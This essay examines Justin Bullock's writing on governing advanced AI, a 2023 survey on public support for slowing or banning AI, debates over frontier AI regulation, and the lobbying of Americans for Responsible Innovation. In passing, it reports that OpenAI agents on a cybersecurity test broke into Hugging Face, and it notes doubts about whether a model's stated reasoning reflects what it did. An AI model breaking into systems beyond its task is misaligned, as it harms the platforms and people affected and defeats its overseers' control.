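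That same month, Bullock wrote a shorter version for ARI, *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, which is firmer in places. Bullock calls for technical safeguards, human oversight and advance planning. An algorithm should have to explain its recommendation to an official, who "must formally approve high-stakes outcomes." Governments from city councils to Congress should hold exercises on how they would govern if advanced AI were everywhere.

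The ARI version drops digital twins and antitrust. It warns that criminals, rogue companies and hostile foreign actors could get ahead of the government. But its proposals are mostly about the government's own use of AI, so they do more to prevent a despotic Leviathan than an absent one.

### Whether human review can work

Suppose an agent decides 10,000 unemployment claims a day. At five minutes each, checking them all would take more than 800 hours, a full day's work for about a hundred officials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents across government departments now act too fast and too often for an accountable official to review each act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that even where oversight is possible, its cost can undermine the reason for using an autonomous agent. Bullock's proposal reduces the load by requiring approval only for high-stakes outcomes. But someone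 has to identify those, and if the agent does it, the official never sees the ones it missed.

Reviewers may also be unable to judge what they see. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make this argument about policing. A narrow tool has a measurable error rate, but there is often no agreed standard for whether a general-purpose model's written analysis is right. An officer has to read a witness statement to check a summary of it, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks recommend that police pause operational use of such models until there is adequate evidence. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) argues that studies of chatbots will not provide that evidence for agents, because a person can read each of a chatbot's answers, while an agent works across several systems with no review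 at each step.

Still, courts have long reviewed agencies that know more than judges do. Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that judges check whether an agency gave its true reasons and considered the evidence, even when they cannot tell whether its decision was correct. The paper is about decisions on how to govern AI, but the method could apply more widely.

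In the later article, Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system's purpose, testing and changes, and that courts defer to agencies that audit their systems properly. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, and courts and Congress could use AI to examine the records. This handles the problem of speed better than requiring a signature on every case. But it depends on the AI's stated reasons being the real ones, and Bullock and colleagues concede that researchers are still studying how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what it did.

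Appeals are another option. *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, a sympathetic response to the paper, says people should always be able to appeal an AI decision to a human. Officials would then review only the contested cases and hear from claimants who may know facts the system lacked, though AI-written appeals could bring back the flood that Hammond described. Formal approval makes most sense for a few grave decisions, such as whether to prosecute someone, where an official has time to study the evidence. For benefit claims, audits and appeals would probably catch more mistakes.

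### Whether the corridor can guide policy

A government that wanted to stay in the corridor would need to know its own position. Acemoglu and Robinson describe countries' paths in words but do not plot them. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four AI models score the power of the state and of society in twelve countries, mostly decade by decade. All but Zambia ended up roughly where the book's categories suggest. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the models' training data probably included similar judgments.

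Songhori also compared one model's scores with V-Dem, an index built from experts' ratings. The two matched to some extent on changes in society's power, but hardly at all on changes in state power for most countries. V-Dem's measure of state power covers control of territory, which is almost complete in established states, while the model scored state capacity more broadly. AGI would mainly affect that broader capacity, so the part of the corridor that matters most here is also the hardest to measure. Songhori's boundaries are only illustrative, and a government cannot use them to tell when it is about to cross one.

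According to the book, the corridor widens as state and society both grow stronger. AGI that strengthened both at a similar pace might therefore leave more room for liberty. The danger would come from one getting far ahead of the other.

The two dangers often call for opposite policies. Encryption protects dissidents from the state, but it also protects criminals from the police. Quick adoption of AI helps an agency keep up with fraud, but it also gives the agency new means of surveillance. Bullock and colleagues suggest ways to ease these conflicts, such as breaking privacy only in defined circumstances, sharing one fact from a record without revealing the rest, and restricting access to dangerous capabilities as governments do in biotechnology. They give no test for which danger should take priority when such compromises fail.

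Other writers do weigh the dangers. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls a superintelligent system could defeat any opposition, even if the system is aligned. On that view, concentrated power would be by far the greater threat. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, doubt that the path to a good future is so narrow. They are answering other authors, but their reasoning also applies here. They argue that Marx saw real problems in industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis, but markets and democratic government adapted in ways nobody could have foreseen. Goldstein and Salib accept that institutions will need new designs, for example because AI voters would be easy to copy.

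The example of the factory workers is a reason to be less confident. They had leverage partly because employers and states needed them, and citizens would lose much of that leverage if AI agents did most of the work, including the government's. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' cooperation has little reason to give power back, while an overwhelmed agency can still buy better tools or hire more staff. So when reducing one danger would increase the other and the evidence is even, there is a case for risking some disorder rather than more surveillance. That case is much weaker for capabilities that would let a small group do irreversible harm, where the comparison with biotechnology is a good one.

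## Survey research and policy advocacy

Whether governments adopt safeguards like these depends partly on what voters want. Bullock has studied public opinion on AI regulation, and ARI, where he now works, lobbies for such regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey run by the Sentience Institute, where Bullock was a research fellow. Between May and July 2023, 1,099 American adults answered the survey online. The sample closely matched the census on age, education, race, gender, income and region.

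### Support for slowing or banning advanced AI

People rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so 4 was neutral. The average score was 4.79 for three statements about slowing AI development through public campaigns or regulation, and 4.71 for three about banning AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient machines.

Bullock and colleagues call this support strong, but both averages are less than a point above neutral, and answers varied a good deal. More surprisingly, bans had almost as much support as slowing AI down. A worldwide ban on the largest data centers, a drastic policy, scored 4.64, compared with 4.90 for regulation that slows AI. Many people may not have distinguished much between the two in 2023.

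The survey also asked about the dangers of AI, and people were least inclined to agree that it is likely to cause human extinction (3.86) and most inclined to agree that it may harm future generations (5.07). Bullock and colleagues averaged four such answers into a score for perceived risk, which was the best predictor of support for regulation. People who scored one standard deviation (1.6 points) higher on perceived risk typically scored 0.49 standard deviations (about 0.8 points) higher on support for slowing AI and 0.59 standard deviations (almost 1 point) higher on support for bans.

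Age, gender, politics and other background factors explained only 6 to 8 percent of the variation in people's answers. Adding trust raised this to between 20 and 28 percent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent. That is a lot for a survey of attitudes, but the questions overlap, since anyone who thinks AI will probably cause human extinction has a reason to want a ban on the most powerful AI.

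### The puzzle about trust in government

Bullock and colleagues report that people with more trust in government favor regulation, but the survey did not find that they also favor slowing AI or bans. On the one question directly about trusting governments with AI, people with more trust were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one) and of bans (−0.20). With a broader index of three questions, both correlations were close to zero.

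The sign changes because people who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies and the technology itself, and people who trusted those saw less need for rules. The regression compares people who trust companies and AI equally. Of two such people, the one who trusts government more will probably be a little keener on regulation, perhaps because she thinks officials would do it properly.

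Before perceived risk is included, one standard deviation more trust in government adds 0.09 to support for slowing AI. It also tends to come with 0.68 more trust in companies and 0.62 more trust in AI. Each unit of trust in companies lowers support by 0.21, and each unit of trust in AI lowers it by 0.38. The sum is 0.09 − 0.14 − 0.24, or −0.29, almost exactly the simple correlation between trust in government and support for slowing AI.

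Another problem with the index is that two of its three questions ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Respondents rated governments about 4.8 for power but 3.1 for trust. In the full model, the index is associated with 0.16 more support for slowing AI, while answers to the direct question about trust are associated with 0.08 more. Believing that regulation can work may therefore matter as much as trusting the regulator. A campaigner would find more supporters of slowing AI among people who distrust the companies than among people who trust the government.

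A single survey cannot show what causes what. Fear of AI may lead people to support regulation, but people who already dislike the technology may also agree with any statement against it. Favero and Bullock argued in 2015 that when the same people answer all the questions at once, only an independent source of data can remove the resulting bias. The 2025 study has no independent source. Bullock and colleagues ran a statistical check for the problem, acknowledged that it was not conclusive, and noted that the survey's focus on risk may have influenced people's answers.

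Opinion may also have changed since 2023. In September 2026, according to its *News* page, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) released a poll in which voters of both parties rejected the idea that AI safety is a "hoax". Voters could reject that idea without being very worried about AI, and ARI campaigns for regulation. In a separate statement, ARI cited Pew polling in which three times as many adults worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI as worried that it would do too much. The Pew result is better evidence because Pew does not lobby on AI regulation, though wanting more regulation is a much weaker position than wanting a ban.

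### Regulating frontier AI

In July 2023, as the survey was ending, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out what such regulation might look like. Bullock was one of 24 authors, who came from AI companies, universities, think tanks and a law firm. According to a note on the first page, being an author does not mean endorsing every claim, so Bullock may not agree with everything in the paper.

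"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anderljung and colleagues instead defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that a dangerous model remains dangerous after newer ones overtake it, so a definition based on risk would eventually cover models far behind the state of the art. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a law and suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of computing power.

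They gave three reasons for regulating these models before anyone puts them to a particular use:

- dangerous abilities can appear without warning during training;
- developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release;
- models spread quickly. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, people had posted it online within a week.

Under the proposals, experts, companies and consumer representatives would develop safety standards together. Developers would assess each model's dangers, let outside experts test it, use the results to decide whether to release it, and monitor it after release. Disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection would help regulators learn what companies were building. To enforce the standards, Anderljung and colleagues discussed voluntary certification, fines and, for the most dangerous models, licenses.

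A license could apply to releasing a model or to developing it. The case for licensing development is that, before a model is released, thieves can steal it and companies already use it internally. But Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023.

### Too weak or too strong

A LessWrong commentary, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, called the proposals "unambitious". Its writer thought the authors had suggested licensing halfheartedly and had not said when a company should have to stop training a model. The authors had discussed barring a company from the market after it repeatedly ignored a regulator, but the critic argued that even one violation could kill everyone, so the government needed to be able to prevent it.

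Bullock accepted that the tools were not ambitious. He thought the aim had been to find immediate steps that a very mixed group could agree on, and he saw their agreement as progress. He knew of no way to guarantee perfect compliance and did not think current models required it. The idea was to have an ordinary regulatory process running before models became capable enough to kill everyone. He also thought publicly shaming a company might work better than people assumed.

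Markus Anderljung, the lead author, went further in his own reply. He thought governments would need something like licensing, and that cloud companies might have to check whether customers buying large amounts of computing power had a license. He wrote that recommendations from so many authors tend to be weaker, but that a broad coalition was worth it. The critic was not persuaded, since other documents with wide support had contained stronger recommendations. Bullock was right that no regulator gets perfect compliance, but an inspector who can halt a training run may be able to prevent harm instead of only punishing it afterward with a fine.

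Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, whom Anderljung and colleagues had thanked for feedback, raised the opposite objection. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that because nobody can make a general-purpose tool impossible to misuse, the only way to make a model "safe" is to keep it from the public and offer a restricted service such as a chatbot. In his view, the company's staff and anyone who stole the model would still have full access to it, and would gain great power if AI became very powerful.

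Howard argued that licensing would make this worse because newcomers would need permission to compete, and the licensing board might become the most powerful body in the world. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* likewise describes AI companies' lobbying for licenses as an attempt to capture their regulator. Howard wanted governments to regulate risky uses, such as in medicine, and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

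Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged that regulation can entrench established companies, and they suggested subsidies to help smaller ones comply. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of the paper, says the rules would probably affect only a few rich companies. This addresses the complaint about burdens on small developers, but not Howard's main worry about the power of those few companies.

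Bullock had some sympathy with this worry, since he had argued on LessWrong for spreading power more widely. But he also saw serious risks in the open release that Howard favored.

Howard's weakest claim is that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do harm only when someone uses them. Developers use models long before they release them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR described that August. Rules that applied only from release would have come too late. This objection doesn't undermine his argument about concentrated power, which is a good reason to prefer audits and reporting wherever they would be enough.

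That is roughly what American states have chosen so far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires critical incidents to be reported within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Licensing has not become law, though Senator Adam Schiff has proposed a bill that would require approval before the release of an advanced model (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

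### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend founded, tries to get laws of this kind through Congress. Its *AI Policy Advocacy in the Public Interest* describes ARI's mission as helping policymakers govern fast-moving technologies in a way that "protects the public while continuing to foster innovation." ARI's board of advisers includes two of Bullock's co-authors, Samuel Hammond from the AGI paper and Gillian Hadfield from the frontier paper. ARI says that advisers have no authority over its decisions.

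ARI does not name its donors on its pages about its mission, staff and priorities. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, describes it as a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby extensively and does not have to publish its donors' names. The entry puts ARI's lobbying spending at $1.1 million in 2024 and $2.1 million in 2025. ARI asks AI companies for much more openness than it shows about its own funding, and the public could better judge its campaigns if it listed its funders.

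Many of the positions in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Our Priorities* resemble the 2023 proposals. ARI wants reporting requirements for the largest models, tests for dangerous abilities and protection for employees who warn the public. It also wants a firm legal basis for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that a later administration could not simply close it. *Our Priorities* does not include licensing. ARI also supports tighter controls on chip exports and faster permits for data centers, which makes it hard to describe as simply hostile to the industry. In 2024 it led a campaign with ITI, a technology trade association, to write the center's predecessor into law.

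Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees most sharply with industry over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would block state AI laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed it as a way to avoid a "50-state patchwork" in *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws* that the plan would remove state protections and discourage new liability for harm to children. Carson has compared the situation to social media, where lawmakers delayed for a decade.

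State laws are a patchwork, with different deadlines in California and New York, but a company can meet both by reporting within 72 hours. The Chamber's argument would be much stronger if one state required what another prohibited. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has also tried to show that state laws do no harm. Its *Research* page lists a 2025 paper that used internet search data to argue that such laws may encourage people to adopt AI. Search data can measure public interest in AI, but not what the laws cost developers.

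ARI's demands became firmer in 2026. On September 16, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, ARI and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to independent evaluation four days earlier, but the signatories said voluntary promises go only as far as companies allow. In October, ARI criticized a draft federal bill from Anthropic over its safety standards, compliance checks, and effect on state laws.

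Later that month ARI proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Howard had warned in 2023 that companies with the best models could use them to build better ones and leave everyone else behind. Disclosure would at least let the government see this happening, without deciding who may take part.

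In November 2026, Daniel Castro, a critic of the wider movement for regulation, warned in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* that an alliance of left and right populists could hold back American companies and limit the economic benefits of AI. He did not name ARI, and much of the agenda he described, such as pauses in AI development and moratoriums on data centers, is not among ARI's priorities. Like ARI, he supports federal safety research and the government's AI standards center. He and ARI would still disagree about binding rules for AI models. Castro is right that such rules have costs, and the September letter includes no estimate of them.

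Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. ARI may therefore have to choose between a weak federal law and none. If the weak law also overrode state laws, having none would be better by ARI's own standards. This may be why ARI launched a state-level advocacy program in September 2026.

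None of this shows what Bullock thinks about each bill. ARI's statements carry the names of communications staff, and its research page credits other people with every report from April 2025 to August 2026. Those credits are not entirely reliable, since ARI's website lists one report under two different names. A vice president of policy may also well shape work he does not sign. ARI published his short article on governing in the age of AGI under his own name. In the survey study, which came out the same year, he and his co-authors contrasted the public's wish for regulation with the "current accelerationist policies of U.S. policymakers." They reported the support for bans but did not call for one.
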